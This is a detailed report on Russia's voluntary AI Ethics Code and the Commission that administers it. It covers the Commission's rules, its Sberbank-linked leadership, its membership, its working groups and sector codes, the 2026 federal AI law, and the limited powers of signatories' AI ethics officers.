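# Russia's Commission for the Implementation of the AI Ethics Code: structure, leadership and handling of complaints

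## The AI Ethics Code, the AI Alliance and the place of the Commission

Russia's AI Ethics Code (the Code) is a voluntary set of principles for organisations that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence for civilian purposes. An industry association, the AI Alliance (the Alliance), developed the text, and the first signatories, including Sberbank and Yandex, signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. The Commission for the Implementation of the AI Ethics Code (the Commission), an elected body of signatories' representatives, has been responsible since May 2022 for admitting new signatories, interpreting the Code and answering questions and complaints about it. Neither the Alliance nor the Commission is a state body, although the state was involved in the Code from the beginning.

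### Origins and scope of the Code

In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI and asked the profession and business to help shape it. The Alliance then wrote one jointly with the Economic Development Ministry and the Analytical Center, a research body under the Russian government, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The Alliance had six members at the time: Sberbank, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the internet companies Yandex and VK, the telecoms operator MTS, and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. All six signed the Code, as did representatives of the Skolkovo innovation centre, Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security firm InfoWatch and the property platform Cian. TASS also reported that the Code would become part of the federal AI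 project and the national strategy for the information society. This gave the voluntary Code a place in government planning before there was a body to oversee it.

The English text of the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* covers only civilian systems, and only ethical questions that national legislation, international rules and technical regulations do not yet cover. Organisations that join agree to follow its recommendations, and most provisions use the wording "should" or "are encouraged". Companies have a small incentive to sign, because those who grant support measures or do business with them may take their membership into account.

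The principles fall into six groups. The first gives priority to people's rights and interests and asks developers to respect human autonomy, obey the law, check their data and algorithms for intentional discrimination, and assess risks. Developers should also take responsibility in proportion to the risk their systems pose. Humans, never the systems, are responsible for the consequences. Organisations should use AI for its intended purpose and where it benefits people, put the development of the technology ahead of competition between firms, and give users reliable information about what a system can do and where it may fail. The Code prohibits any use of a system capable of purposefully harming people, property or the environment, and it places the use of "general" AI under state control. Its rule on discrimination has an exception for companies that openly declare that they sort users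 by traits such as age or social status.

About 30 organisations had signed the Code before the Commission existed, more than 200 by 2023 and more than 400 by late July 2024. The largest increase came afterwards, when 423 organisations signed at the International Technology Congress. The Commission later reported more than 900 signatories, and by 16 April 2026 its website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, listed 1,294, about a third of which had joined at that congress. Some signatories are foreign, including 15 companies that signed at a Russia–Africa forum and organisations from Belarus that joined in several rounds. These totals are poor evidence of how carefully signatories follow the Code, since much of the signing happens at industry forums and an applicant needs little more than a form and the Commission's approval.

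### What the Commission is

The Code's signatories and the AI ethics officers they appoint to carry it out created the Commission at a general meeting on 30 May 2022. They elected Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank as chair, as the Alliance announced in *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia* (2022).

The Commission works under its own regulation, the AI Alliance's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (the Commission rules). Clause 1.1 defines the Commission as a collegial body of a voluntary association of commercial, scientific and public organisations. Its authority over a company therefore depends on that company's decision to join.

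The Commission's most concrete function is admitting signatories. An organisation applies in writing or through an online form and becomes a signatory once the Commission approves it. If the Commission has doubts, it can discuss the candidate further or refer the case to the Supervisory Board, which ranks above it, or to the assembly of all the ethics officers. Once an organisation is admitted, the secretariat has one working day to publish its name and that of its ethics officer in the public register.

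The Commission also monitors how signatories carry out the Code, may ask them for information, and prepares an annual report on implementation. It can propose that the Supervisory Board expel a signatory for a breach or reward a leading one. It also drafts recommendations on regulation and proposes changes to legislation where it sees a need. The Commission therefore vets members and monitors their conduct while giving them a way to influence rules that the state may later impose on them. This is fairly common in self-regulation, but it matters when assessing the Commission's description of its work as oversight.

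### Clause 1.4

The AI Alliance's rules limit the Commission most in clause 1.4, under which it does not consider how the Code is implemented in the work of executive, legislative or judicial bodies, oversight and inspection agencies, or the Bank of Russia.

The Commission cannot examine, for example, a ministry's use of an algorithm to decide who receives a benefit, a court's use of software to draft rulings, or an inspectorate's use of a model to choose whom to inspect. AI can seriously damage a person's rights in all of these cases. Military systems are also excluded, so the Commission has no say over the state's own use of AI in most of the areas where the state exercises power over people.

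This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. The Code's definition of an "AI actor" includes people who write regulations and standards, and the AI Alliance's site lists the government first among those the Code addresses. The Commission also has a working group on AI in the justice system, with a member from a city court in the Amur Region. That group can develop a general position on AI in courts, but under the wording of clause 1.4 it cannot consider what a particular court did.

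The clause mentions public authorities and the central bank but not state-owned companies, so Sberbank appears to be within the Commission's reach. A private signatory that sells a system to a ministry is a harder case. Its own conduct as a developer looks like a proper subject for the Commission, but an inquiry could hardly go far without examining the ministry's use of the product, and the rules give no guidance on where to stop.

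### The bodies around the Commission

As the Commission's secretariat, the Alliance organises meetings, keeps the minutes, runs the votes and handles day-to-day business between sessions. This gives an association of large AI companies a good deal of influence over a body that supervises AI companies, even if the elected members make the formal decisions.

The Supervisory Board (Наблюдательный совет) is formally above the Commission. It brings together public authorities, business, developers, research organisations and religious denominations on questions of AI ethics and state policy. It receives the annual report and proposals to expel a signatory or amend the Code. The AI Alliance's rules do not name the Board's members and leave its procedure to a separate regulation. Their only indication of how it is organised is a passing reference to its "co-chairs". In April 2026 the Commission's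 website listed the members of the Commission, the working groups and the International Expert Council, but not those of the Board, and none of its news headlines concerned a Board meeting. The Board may meet without publicity, but the site gives no sign that it meets at all. This matters because two of the Commission's more important functions are reporting to the Board and proposing expulsions to it.

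The AI Ethics Advisory Council is a newer and much more visible body. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* page listed 30 members on 30 April 2026. Of these, 23 are the Commission's voting members and its executive secretary. The other seven represent religious institutions: five come from bodies of the Russian Orthodox Church, one from the Spiritual Assembly of Muslims of Russia and one from the Federation of Jewish Communities. The Council's purpose is to advise on the moral side of technological development, and it takes requests from the public through a separate form.

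The page gives neither a founding date nor a chair. Neznamov is listed first, out of alphabetical order, which suggests but does not prove that he leads the Council. The Commission's news list, which runs from newest to oldest, places the Council's first organisational meeting just after a signing ceremony on 17 September, most likely in 2025. The Council was therefore probably founded between September 2025 and April 2026.

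In April 2026 the International Expert Council on AI Ethics had 40 members from 23 countries, twelve of them African, and none from the United States, China or India. Many members run small technology or consulting companies, and others teach at universities. The Council is led by Fadwa AlBawardi, who heads a consultancy in Saudi Arabia, and Sergey Kladko of Neimark University in Russia, who is also a member of the Commission. One of its priorities is an international document on how different cultures interpret and apply common ethical principles. Under the Commission rules, the Council has no part in admitting signatories or judging their conduct.

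### The state's own AI bodies

Since early 2026 the Commission has been easy to confuse with two state bodies. One is the presidential commission on the development of AI technologies, which Putin created in February. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, listed its members in *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard*. They include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service, several economic ministers and German Gref, the head of Sberbank. The presidential commission is responsible for analysing the main risks and threats from AI and coordinating the response. It also coordinates the AI work of federal agencies, regional governments and the central bank, all of which clause 1.4 puts beyond the ethics Commission's reach.

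The second body is a government subcommittee. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved its membership on 6 March 2026, according to the law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). Its ministers and officials are to coordinate the use of AI in the economy, social services and public administration, develop criteria for Russian models, and plan data centres and state support. KKMP describes a three-tier system that does not include the ethics Commission. The presidential commission is at the top, followed by the subcommittee as the government's operational headquarters, and then by task forces under the regional governors.

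The two commissions nonetheless have personal and corporate links, mainly through Sberbank, which employs the ethics Commission's chair and whose chief executive sits on the presidential commission. Dmitry Grigorenko, who was a co-chair of the presidential commission and the first head of the subcommittee, left the government in October 2026 and became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko replaced him as co-chair on 26 November, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). Chernyshenko had quoted the Code at a youth festival in September, saying that responsibility for decisions must stay with a human, according to *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) by the state broadcaster RT.

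### The AI law of 2026

Russia now also has a federal law on AI. The Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on a draft on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. It became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July. The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and most of the concrete duties follow on 1 March 2027, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) by the law firm sl.legal.

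This matters for the Code because, under the gap-filling rule in its preamble, it no longer covers anything the law regulates. The earlier draft would have removed much of the Code's coverage, since it applied to the whole AI market and divided liability among developers, operators and users. In a May interview for Kommersant's *«Обучение ИИ на авторских текстах трудно назвать цитированием»* (2026), Alexander Zhuravlev, a lawyer who worked on the regulation, suggested that its drafters may have wanted to move the industry from voluntary ethical rules into law. The presidential council on civil legislation criticised the earlier draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

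The law that parliament passed is much narrower. It deals with large foundation models, which are general-purpose systems with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, notes that the detailed rules on liability are gone. The remaining provisions mostly concern "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of Russian-controlled system that can receive state support. Their developers must keep the models secure, set operating rules and maintain safety documentation. Large online platforms must let users label AI-generated content, but users are not required to label it.

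Most of what the Code covers therefore remains outside the new law. The law does not apply to a bank's credit-scoring model with a few million parameters, or to a small hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants, though other legislation, such as that on personal data, may. The Code's recommendations on human supervision and on telling people when they are dealing with a machine also go well beyond anything in the law firms' accounts of the statute. In October 2026, *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026), a partner feature in the business daily Vedomosti, credited the Commission with maintaining a layer of "soft law" that reacts to new technology faster than legislation does. It also listed disputed questions, including whether high-risk systems need registration and audits and who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake.

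The boundary is likely to move again. After the July vote, the Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework and promised that deputies would return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). By August, a working group had drafted amendments that could require users to label the images, audio and video they make with AI, according to CNews' *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026). If the amendments pass, labelling this material will be a legal duty, and the Commission will have less to interpret.

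## The chair, the members and the working groups

Under the Commission's rules, candidates apply in writing to its secretariat, and the signatories' AI ethics officers then elect the members and the chair at their assembly. People from outside the signatories can join only as non-voting observers, at the Commission's invitation or on the Supervisory Board's recommendation.

### Elections, quorum and votes

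The Commission must have an odd number of members, with a minimum of seven. Clause 4.3 of the Commission rules also requires a balance, on equal terms, between commercial organisations on one side and scientific and public organisations on the other. It sets no quota and does not define a public organisation. Members serve two-year terms and can stand again any number of times.

A member whose employer leaves the register loses the seat automatically. The other members can vote by simple majority to remove anyone who misses more than two meetings in a row without good reason. A majority can also remove a member "in other cases", under a catch-all provision that lists no grounds. The Commission meets at least once a quarter, in person or by video, unless a majority votes for a different interval.

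Half the members make a quorum, and a proposal needs more than half the votes cast, so a tie fails. In April 2026 the Commission had 22 voting members, so 11 could hold a meeting and as few as six could make a decision. The same thresholds apply to remote votes between meetings. Removal under the catch-all provision is probably harder, because its wording refers to a majority of the members, which would be 12.

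A quorum of this size is practical for a body that has to approve hundreds of applications. But the rules set no higher threshold for more serious decisions, so six votes could admit a small software company or send the Supervisory Board a proposal to expel a company as large as Yandex.

### The chair's powers

Under clause 6.1 of the Commission rules, the chair must approve every decision that the members pass by vote. If the chair withholds approval, the rules set no deadline, require no reasons and give the members no way to override the refusal. Read literally, this gives the chair a veto, but approval may be only a formality, since the chair also signs the Commission's documents and there is no public record of a refusal.

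The chair also has considerable control over business before it reaches a vote. The chair approves the agenda, date and form of each meeting, and decides which questions go to a remote vote and when that vote closes. The chair can also propose a bureau, a smaller body of members whose functions the rules don't specify, and invite government officials to attend meetings. A majority of the members can ask for an extraordinary meeting, but the chair would still approve its agenda.

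There is no separate procedure for removing a chair mid-term. The chair counts as a member under the rules, so the general removal clause may apply. If it does, the chair would formally have to approve their own removal.

### Andrey Neznamov and Sofia Fokina

Andrey Neznamov has been the Commission's only chair. According to the AI Alliance's founding announcement, the officers elected him in May 2022, when he headed the working group on regulation at the Alliance, the industry's association, and was managing director of the AI regulation centre at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The officers re-elected him on 26 July 2024, according to the Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). By then he headed Sberbank's Center for Human-Centered AI, a post he still held in April 2026. In June 2025 the Alliance also listed him as secretary general of the AI Alliance Network, an international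 grouping.

Neznamov also belongs to at least four of the seven working groups, including the one meant to assess how well signatories carry out the Code. He therefore helps prepare some of the Commission decisions that he approves as chair.

The Commission's executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, works at the same Sberbank centre. The AI Alliance's Advisory Council page describes Neznamov as the centre's director and Fokina as its head. This is probably a translation problem, since the Alliance's main site lists her as a head of programme at Sberbank. The Commission rules do not mention an executive secretary and assign the administrative work to the Alliance, so the post must have developed in practice. Fokina is not a voting member, but an executive secretary ordinarily handles the papers and correspondence that members rely on, and she and the chair have the same employer.

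The overlap extends to the Commission's largest publication, the AI Alliance's *White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024). Neznamov compiled it, Alexander Krainov of Yandex was its scientific editor, and Fokina was one of the editors. A small group, with Sberbank staff at its centre, therefore has a large share in both the Commission's procedure and its published views, though this is not improper in a voluntary industry body.

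### Who the members are

The first Commission had ten voting members, including the chair. The officers elected 16 in July 2024, and by April 2026 there were 22. The count of 16 excludes one entry in the English text of the AI Alliance's 2024 announcement, which combines the names and employers of two members into a third person who does not seem to exist.

The 2024 and 2026 lists compare as follows, with each voting member placed by main employer.

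| Type of employer | July 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and telecoms companies, including Sberbank | 3 | 7 |
| Universities | 7 | 7 |
| Medical companies and research centres | 3 | 3 |
| Industry associations | 1 | 3 |
| Lawyers' professional body | 1 | 1 |
| Skolkovo Foundation | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 22 |

All the net growth came from industry. The new company members work for the telecoms operators MTS and VimpelCom, the software developer LANIT-TERKOM and the INSEK group. The new association members come from RUSSOFT, a software industry association, and from the AI Alliance, whose first deputy director general, Stanislav Kulbyatsky, now votes on the Commission while the Alliance serves as its secretariat. Among the universities, Ksenia Ekimova of the Plekhanov University of Economics left and Sergey Kladko of Neimark University joined. Andrey Kuleshov's classification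 is uncertain because the Alliance's member list places him at the Center for Global IT Cooperation, a non-profit organisation, while its Advisory Council page places him at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT). The table uses the MIPT affiliation.

Whether this meets the balance rule depends on how one counts the associations. Nine of the 22 voting members work for companies, if the two private medical firms are included, which puts business in the minority. But RUSSOFT, the Alliance and the Internet Video Association exist to represent companies, and counting them as business gives it 12 votes, a majority. By the same method, business had six of the 16 votes in 2024. No voting member represents a consumer or patient organisation.

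Despite the odd-number rule, the Commission had 10 members in 2022, 16 in 2024 and 22 in April 2026, counting the chair but not observers. The 2026 list has 23 names, but one is Sergey Astakhov of the government's Analytical Center, an observer whose title is mistranslated as "Supervisor" on the English site. Counting observers as members would not explain the discrepancy, because the 2024 list had two, which would make 18. The most likely explanation is that the Commission leaves out the chair, which gives nine, 15 and 21 members. However, clause 4.4 expressly treats the chair as a member, and the number of votes is still even if the chair votes too.

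Seven people on the 2026 list were not on the 2024 one, although the terms from the 2024 election had not yet run out. Heads of working groups automatically receive a seat, but none of the seven heads a group. Clause 5.1 of the Commission rules lets the Commission change its own composition in accordance with the rules, and clause 4.3 allows members to be chosen by the officers' vote "or by another method" under the Commission's decisions. The officers may also have held a by-election without publicity. The news headlines on the Commission's site in April 2026 mentioned the July 2024 election but not these additions, so it is unclear how the seven got their seats. If the Commission appointed them itself, nearly a third of its voting members were not elected by the officers.

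The two-year terms from the last known election ended in late July 2026, and there is no public sign of a new election. The Commission has been late before. The first members' terms ran out at the end of May 2024, and the officers chose their successors almost two months later. This time, more than four months had passed by early December. The Commission's regulation does not provide for members to stay on after their terms expire, so if there has been no vote, the present Commission's standing is open to question.

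Turnover slowed after 2024. Four of the nine ordinary members elected in 2022 were still on the commission in 2024: Krainov, Anna Abramova of MGIMO (the foreign ministry's university), Sergey Izrailit of the Skolkovo Foundation and Daria Chirva of ITMO University in St Petersburg. All four remained in 2026, as did 14 of the 15 ordinary members from 2024.

### The three groups created by the rules

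The Commission had seven working groups in April 2026, and they do much of its drafting. Clause 10.3 of the Commission rules established three of them, on risk assessment, best practices and the effectiveness of the Code. The other four deal with medicine, education, justice and journalism. Either the Commission or the officers' assembly can create a group, and its members may include officials and experts from outside the signatories.

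The Commission can delegate particular powers to a working group. This could speed up specialist work, but it would let people the officers never elected make decisions in the Commission's place. The rules set no quorum or voting procedure for groups and do not make clear whether the chair must approve a delegated decision. No such delegation is publicly known.

Abramova and Chirva lead the risk group, which is to develop and monitor a method for assessing the risks of AI systems and their effects on people. It has eight listed members, from Yandex, Sberbank, MTS, universities and research organisations. No finished method appears in the results Neznamov presented to the officers in 2024, or in the account of the Commission's work in Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025).

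Krainov heads the best-practices group, which collects examples of how developers have dealt with ethical problems and chooses which to adopt. According to the English site, the group decides whether they should go into the Code, but its Russian name refers to a separate compendium. The Commission also issues practical guidance. Its November 2023 recommendations on the transparency of algorithms summarise the members' experience and views. They cover what a developer should disclose at the outset and as new information appears, and what a prospective customer needs to know to judge whether a system suits its purpose. Other guidance covers self-driving cars, recommendation services and digital imitations of people.

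The guidance on recommendation services once had its own working group. An earlier version of the AI Alliance's site lists more than 30 members, most of them from companies that run such services, including Yandex, VK, the marketplace Ozon and the food-delivery firm Delivery Club. It also lists a few academics but no representative of users. The company members had the advantage of knowing how the systems worked, but they were also writing recommendations for their own employers. The group was absent from the 2026 list, and the Commission may have closed it once the guidance was out.

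The effectiveness group is the most relevant to whether the Commission oversees signatories. Under clause 10.4 of the rules, it prepares materials for the ethics officers, develops criteria for signatories' compliance with the Code, and assesses how effectively they carry it out. Kuleshov leads the group. It has six listed members, including Neznamov, and is the smallest of the seven groups.

There is no public sign of either the criteria or an assessment. The group's job includes preparing materials for officers, and its entry on the AI Alliance's site links to documents, but no published scorecard, compliance test or finding about a signatory is known. In the AI Alliance's 2024 announcement, Neznamov summarized the first two years, reporting more than 20 signing rounds, over 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions, two industry declarations, recommendations from the working groups and a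 draft of the White Paper. He gave no figure for how many signatories followed the Code, although at the founding in 2022 he had welcomed the creation of "not only the Code, but also the tools to monitor compliance with it". The Commission may have done some assessment in private, but it has not presented any results as evidence that the Code works.

### Justice and journalism

Elena Avakyan, a vice-president of the Federal Chamber of Lawyers, heads the justice group. Its 16 listed members include lawyers, legal scholars, and staff of Sberbank, the facial-recognition company VisionLabs and the legal-information provider GARANT. The group has no known published code or recommendations, and Global Digital Forum listed none in its 2025 inventory of the Commission's documents.

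The journalism group is the newest of the seven. It was not among the six groups that Global Digital Forum counted in mid-2025, but it existed by April 2026. Its leader, Ilia Pomerantsev, runs a technology company and lectures in journalism at Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod. Most members are journalism academics, technology managers or communications specialists, and one is a producer at a youth media outlet. The group is supposed to form a position on AI in journalism and mass communications, but it has no known results yet.

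### The medicine code

Andrey Vorobiev of the medical company Newdiamed heads the medicine group, which develops ethical standards for AI in health care. Its 14 listed members come mainly from companies that make or sell medical AI, with a few from universities and a research centre. The AI Alliance presented a sector code in April 2025 and held a signing ceremony on 25 April. Its *Code of Ethics in the field of AI in medicine and healthcare* aims to address risks to safety and citizens' rights while helping the technology develop, and to improve how patients and doctors perceive AI. The last aim is a little odd in an ethics code, since patients should keep well-founded suspicions of bad products.

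The Ministry of Health already had its own code. GxP News' *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024) lists its basic principles as limited autonomy for AI systems, patient safety and data confidentiality. The ministry had drawn on its own specialists and agreed the text with an interdepartmental working group on AI in medicine. A company selling diagnostic software thus had two sets of ethical principles to consider, the health care regulator's and its own industry's.

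The two sides then appear to have moved towards a single text. On 26 June 2026 the AI Alliance reported in *At the conference “Ethics of Scientific Research and Global Social Transformations”* (2026) that a first version of a consolidated health-care code had been presented. A joint code goes further than the Commission's usual recommendations to the state. If the ministry and the industry adopt it, hospitals would have more reason to take it seriously than they would a code from industry alone.

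### The education code

The education group has produced the most detailed material. Anastasia Ugleva of the Higher School of Economics leads it with Chirva, and most of its members teach at universities. In November 2025 it issued a sector supplement to the Code, with eight principles and 16 recommendations. The published education code is still marked "draft" on its cover. Joining is voluntary, as with the main Code, and the text calls for a review at least once a year.

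Its principle of precaution is stricter than much of the main Code. Under it, a school should adopt an AI product only after testing has confirmed that the product is safe, works correctly and meets ethical standards, and should not adopt one if nobody can assess its risks objectively. Another principle allows AI only where it does not hinder students from learning the skills they are supposed to acquire. The remaining principles cover educational purpose, responsibility, competence, academic honesty, fair access and the value of human contact.

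Under the draft recommendations, schools and universities should not leave critical decisions about staff, or about a student's right to education, to an AI system. They should not rely entirely on language models to write teaching materials, and an expert should check the output. Monitoring that analyses faces to confirm attendance, or speech to detect emotion, requires notice and voluntary, informed consent from everyone involved or their legal representatives. Consent is a weak protection here, since a pupil may find it hard to refuse the school. Under the draft, developers should also protect the native language, national history and regional traditions from distortion, and prefer data in the languages of Russia's peoples where possible.

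A companion document, the education group's "ethical traffic light", sorts uses of AI into green, yellow and red zones. Self-testing, tutoring and translation are green. AI supervision of exams is also green, provided students have a transparent way to appeal. Tracking students' engagement and emotional state is yellow. It requires the consent of the teacher and students, must not identify individuals and must not be used to assess the teacher. The red zone includes using AI to complete a student's assignment, generate a whole research paper or compile rankings that could cause psychological harm or hostility.

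One red-zone entry is hard to apply. It rules out AI systems that were not originally designed or tested for education, which, read strictly, covers most general-purpose chatbots. But the same document lists publicly available generative systems among the tools already used in education, and its yellow zone lets students try using AI to summarise texts and gather literature if they can already do this themselves. A teacher could reconcile the two by counting a school's own trial of a chatbot as testing, but the document does not specify who should test the systems or what standard they must meet. The group describes its classification as context-dependent and calls for constant updates, so it may later clarify this.

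## AI ethics officers inside signatory organisations

Every signatory should have an AI ethics officer, who implements the Code within the organisation and represents the organisation before the Commission. The officer has to get staff, such as a product team or a university department, to follow the recommendations that the working groups write. Officers also elect the Commission, so they have a say in who supervises their employers.

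### Definition and appointment

The AI Alliance's English text of the Code makes AI ethics officers responsible for implementing it and for acting as their organisation's contact on AI ethics. It encourages organisations to appoint an officer when they join or within two months. The Russian text also recommends the two-month limit rather than requiring it, although Kommersant (2021) described it as an obligation soon after the first signing.

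The officer's Russian title, уполномоченный, means roughly "authorised person". Russia's state ombudsmen, such as the federal human rights commissioner, have the same title. A state ombudsman holds public office and hears citizens' complaints about the authorities, whereas an AI ethics officer is an employee with no public powers. The Alliance's English pages often call officers "commissioners", which wrongly suggests that they all sit on the Commission.

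The Code also allows signatories to create internal ethics commissions to discuss the most pressing or disputed questions. Sberbank already had an AI ethics committee in 2021. Kommersant reported that Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the bank's management board, called it one of the bank's most complex committees. The Code joins officers and internal commissions with "and/or", so a signatory could read it as allowing a commission instead of an officer. The Commission rules don't give signatories this choice. A signatory with only an internal commission would also have nobody to vote on its behalf at the officers' assembly.

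### The officer's tasks under the Commission rules

The Commission's rules give officers five tasks. They put the Code into practice and promote AI ethics in their own organisation, represent the organisation's interests at the officers' assembly, and keep it informed of the Commission's work and decisions. They also give the Commission the material it needs, unless doing so would breach confidentiality.

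Most of these tasks are liaison and publicity. The rules do not require officers to investigate colleagues, take complaints or report breaches, and because officers represent the signatory's interests, they are closer to delegates than inspectors. When the Code was new, Alexander Krainov of Yandex said that it let companies tell the public "we are the good ones", Kommersant reported. There is some tension between the officers' tasks, because they have to help spread that message and also notice when it is untrue.

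The secretariat may ask a signatory to replace an officer who misses more than two assemblies, or who repeatedly fails to supply information without good reason. The signatory can refuse, and the rules set no penalty for refusing. With one assembly a year, two years would pass between an officer's first and third absence. Replacing an officer is also a poor remedy when management has told them to withhold the information, because the next officer may well get the same instructions.

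### The officers' assembly

The assembly brings together the officers of all signatories, in person or by video. It approves the Commission rules and elects the chair and members. The Commission convenes it at least once a year, and either the chair or a majority of the officers can call an extraordinary meeting. If each of the 1,294 signatories listed in April 2026 had one officer, a majority would be 648, and organising that many would be hard without a public list of officers.

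The Commission rules do not specify a quorum for the assembly or the majority needed for its decisions. The Commission sets the assembly's procedure and runs its meetings. Sitting Commission members therefore decide what procedure the officers will use to vote on the members' successors, unless the assembly writes a voting procedure into the rules it approves.

The system is circular because signatories choose the officers, the officers elect the Commission, and the Commission monitors the signatories. The Commission also approves new signatories, whose officers can then vote in its elections. The mass signing at the International Technology Congress in 2024 roughly doubled the number of organisations entitled to appoint a voting officer. There is no evidence that the Commission has admitted organisations to win votes, but the rules set no waiting period before new officers can vote.

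Under self-regulation, companies usually help choose who oversees them, and few would join a voluntary scheme that gave them no say in how it was run. The difficulty here is that only signatories can vote. An officer who wants strict monitoring can vote for strict candidates, but the officer represents an employer that may prefer lenient ones.

The officers met again about a year after the founding assembly, when the Code had 187 signatories, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance will address ethical issues* (2023). They set up the medicine working group and added Andrey Vorobiev, Ilia Pomerantsev and Anastasia Ugleva to the Commission partway through its term. It is unclear how seven later members got their seats, but they may have joined the same way.

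The next known assembly re-elected the chair in July 2024. AI Alliance Russia's account of it gives no attendance or vote count, and neither do the announcements of the two earlier meetings, so it is impossible to tell whether most officers took part or a small group decided for the rest. The news headlines on the AI Alliance's ethics site in April 2026 mentioned no later assembly, although the rules call for one every year. The Commission may have held one by video without announcing it.

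### The model officer rules

The AI Alliance's *Типовое положение об Уполномоченном по этике искусственного интеллекта* (the model officer rules) gives the fullest description of the ethics officer's job. It is a draft template from October 2023, with blanks for the signatory to fill in and explanatory notes in the margin. Signatories may write their own versions to suit their industry and structure, so the template's provisions do not bind a company that has not adopted them.

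Under the template, the signatory's management or executive board appoints or elects the officer. The officer reports to a body such as the executive board at least once a year, and the signatory decides what the report must cover. Management can recall the officer early, and the template gives failure to carry out the assigned tasks as one example of a reason. The template does not set the length of the term.

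The signatory has 30 working days to tell the Commission that it has appointed, changed or recalled an officer, and a marginal note allows it to change this deadline too. This notice period fits badly with the secretariat's one-day deadline for publishing the name of a new signatory's officer. A signatory that took the full two months to appoint someone and the full 30 working days to give notice would leave the Commission without a name for more than three months.

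The template makes the officer responsible for the organisation's compliance with the Code. The officer advises and trains staff, helps to settle disputed questions and recommends improvements to management. The officer must also monitor compliance throughout an AI system's life, from design to operation. The officer also advises contractors and affiliates, and informs business partners about the signatory's own compliance. This could matter commercially. According to Kommersant, participants at a 2021 forum on AI ethics said that Russian companies had no ethical requirements for developers but might later use such requirements to choose suppliers.

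The officer can send recommendations to staff and request information from any department, except state and commercial secrets. The exception for commercial secrets is serious because a company could apply it to its source code, training data or test results, which an officer would often need to see. The officer can also write an ethical assessment of a suspected breach, but it goes to management "for consideration and approval", so management may have to approve a finding about its own conduct.

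The template describes these rights as the minimum an officer needs, but they don't include the power to delay a product launch, the right to an independent review or a budget. An officer with a senior post and a sympathetic director could still achieve a good deal, but through their standing in the company rather than these rights.

The ethics officer must run a system for monitoring ethical breaches, set up an internal channel for reporting them, document decisions on compliance, and, when necessary, answer the Commission's requests fully and accurately. The signatory can set its own minimum standards for the monitoring. The template does not specify whether outsiders can use the reporting channel, whether reports can be anonymous, or how quickly the officer must respond. An officer who cannot do the job, for instance because of a conflict of interest, must promptly notify the signatory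 and the Commission and step down.

### An officer who reports an employer

Suppose a recruitment company has signed the Code and adopted the template unchanged. Its officer learns from a colleague that managers have deliberately and secretly set a hiring tool to rank applicants over 50 lower. The Code's exception for openly declared sorting by age cannot apply, because the company has hidden the practice.

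The officer asks the product team for the ranking rules, but the team refuses, saying the rules are a commercial secret. The officer then writes an assessment based on the colleague's account and submits it to management. Management declines to approve it, and the tool is still running although the officer has used the internal procedure.

Clause 3.4 of the model officer rules lets the officer inform the Commission of a probable breach by the signatory or its business partners and provide the information needed to examine it. The Commission rules give officers no express right to report an employer. Clause 3.4 makes no exception for commercial secrets, unlike the next clause, which covers evidence that the signatory does comply. But the officer must also obey the employer's internal regulations, which could include confidentiality rules, and the model rules do not state which provision prevails.

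Officers have weak protection against retaliation. A marginal note calls it "desirable" for the officer's employment contract to rule out disciplinary measures for informing the Commission in the interests of compliance with the Code. The employer would have to agree to this term, presumably before any dispute began, and the two sides could later disagree about whether a report served those interests. The note covers only disciplinary measures, so management could still recall the officer under clause 1.5 and present this as an ordinary change of personnel.

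The company would have to notify the Commission of the recall, and a recall soon after a report would look suspicious. However, the template does not require the company to give reasons, and the Commission cannot reinstate the officer. The company would then appoint a successor, who would also take over the company's vote at the officers' assembly.

Another marginal note appears to go further than clause 3.4. Under it, officers are to be guided above all by the Code and must take measures if the signatory knowingly breaches it. The note refers to clause 4.1.7, but the published text has no such clause, since its fourth section runs from 4.1 to 4.7 without subdivisions.

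An earlier draft may have numbered the seven duties 4.1.1 to 4.1.7. If their order has not changed, the reference is to what is now clause 4.7, under which an officer with a conflict of interest steps down. The officer at the recruitment company would then have to notify the company and the Commission and give up the post just when the company most needed an independent check. The drafters may instead have removed a stronger duty and forgotten to correct the note. The published template gives officers the right to report a breach to the Commission but does not clearly require them to.

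An officer with a duty to report could tell an angry director that they had no choice, but an officer with only a right to report has to defend the decision to use it. Under the template, reporting an employer therefore takes unusual courage or an unusually tolerant management. Officers may find it easier to report a business partner, which clause 3.4 also allows, because the partner does not control their job.

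### Officers in practice

There is little public evidence of how officers work. In 2025, Global Digital Forum presented them as a distinctive feature of the Russian model, writing that each signatory appoints a member of staff as its officer and that officers may be nominated to the Commission. It did not say how many officers there were or describe what any particular officer had done. The Commission says it regularly holds meetings and webinars for officers, but it has not published attendance or training records.

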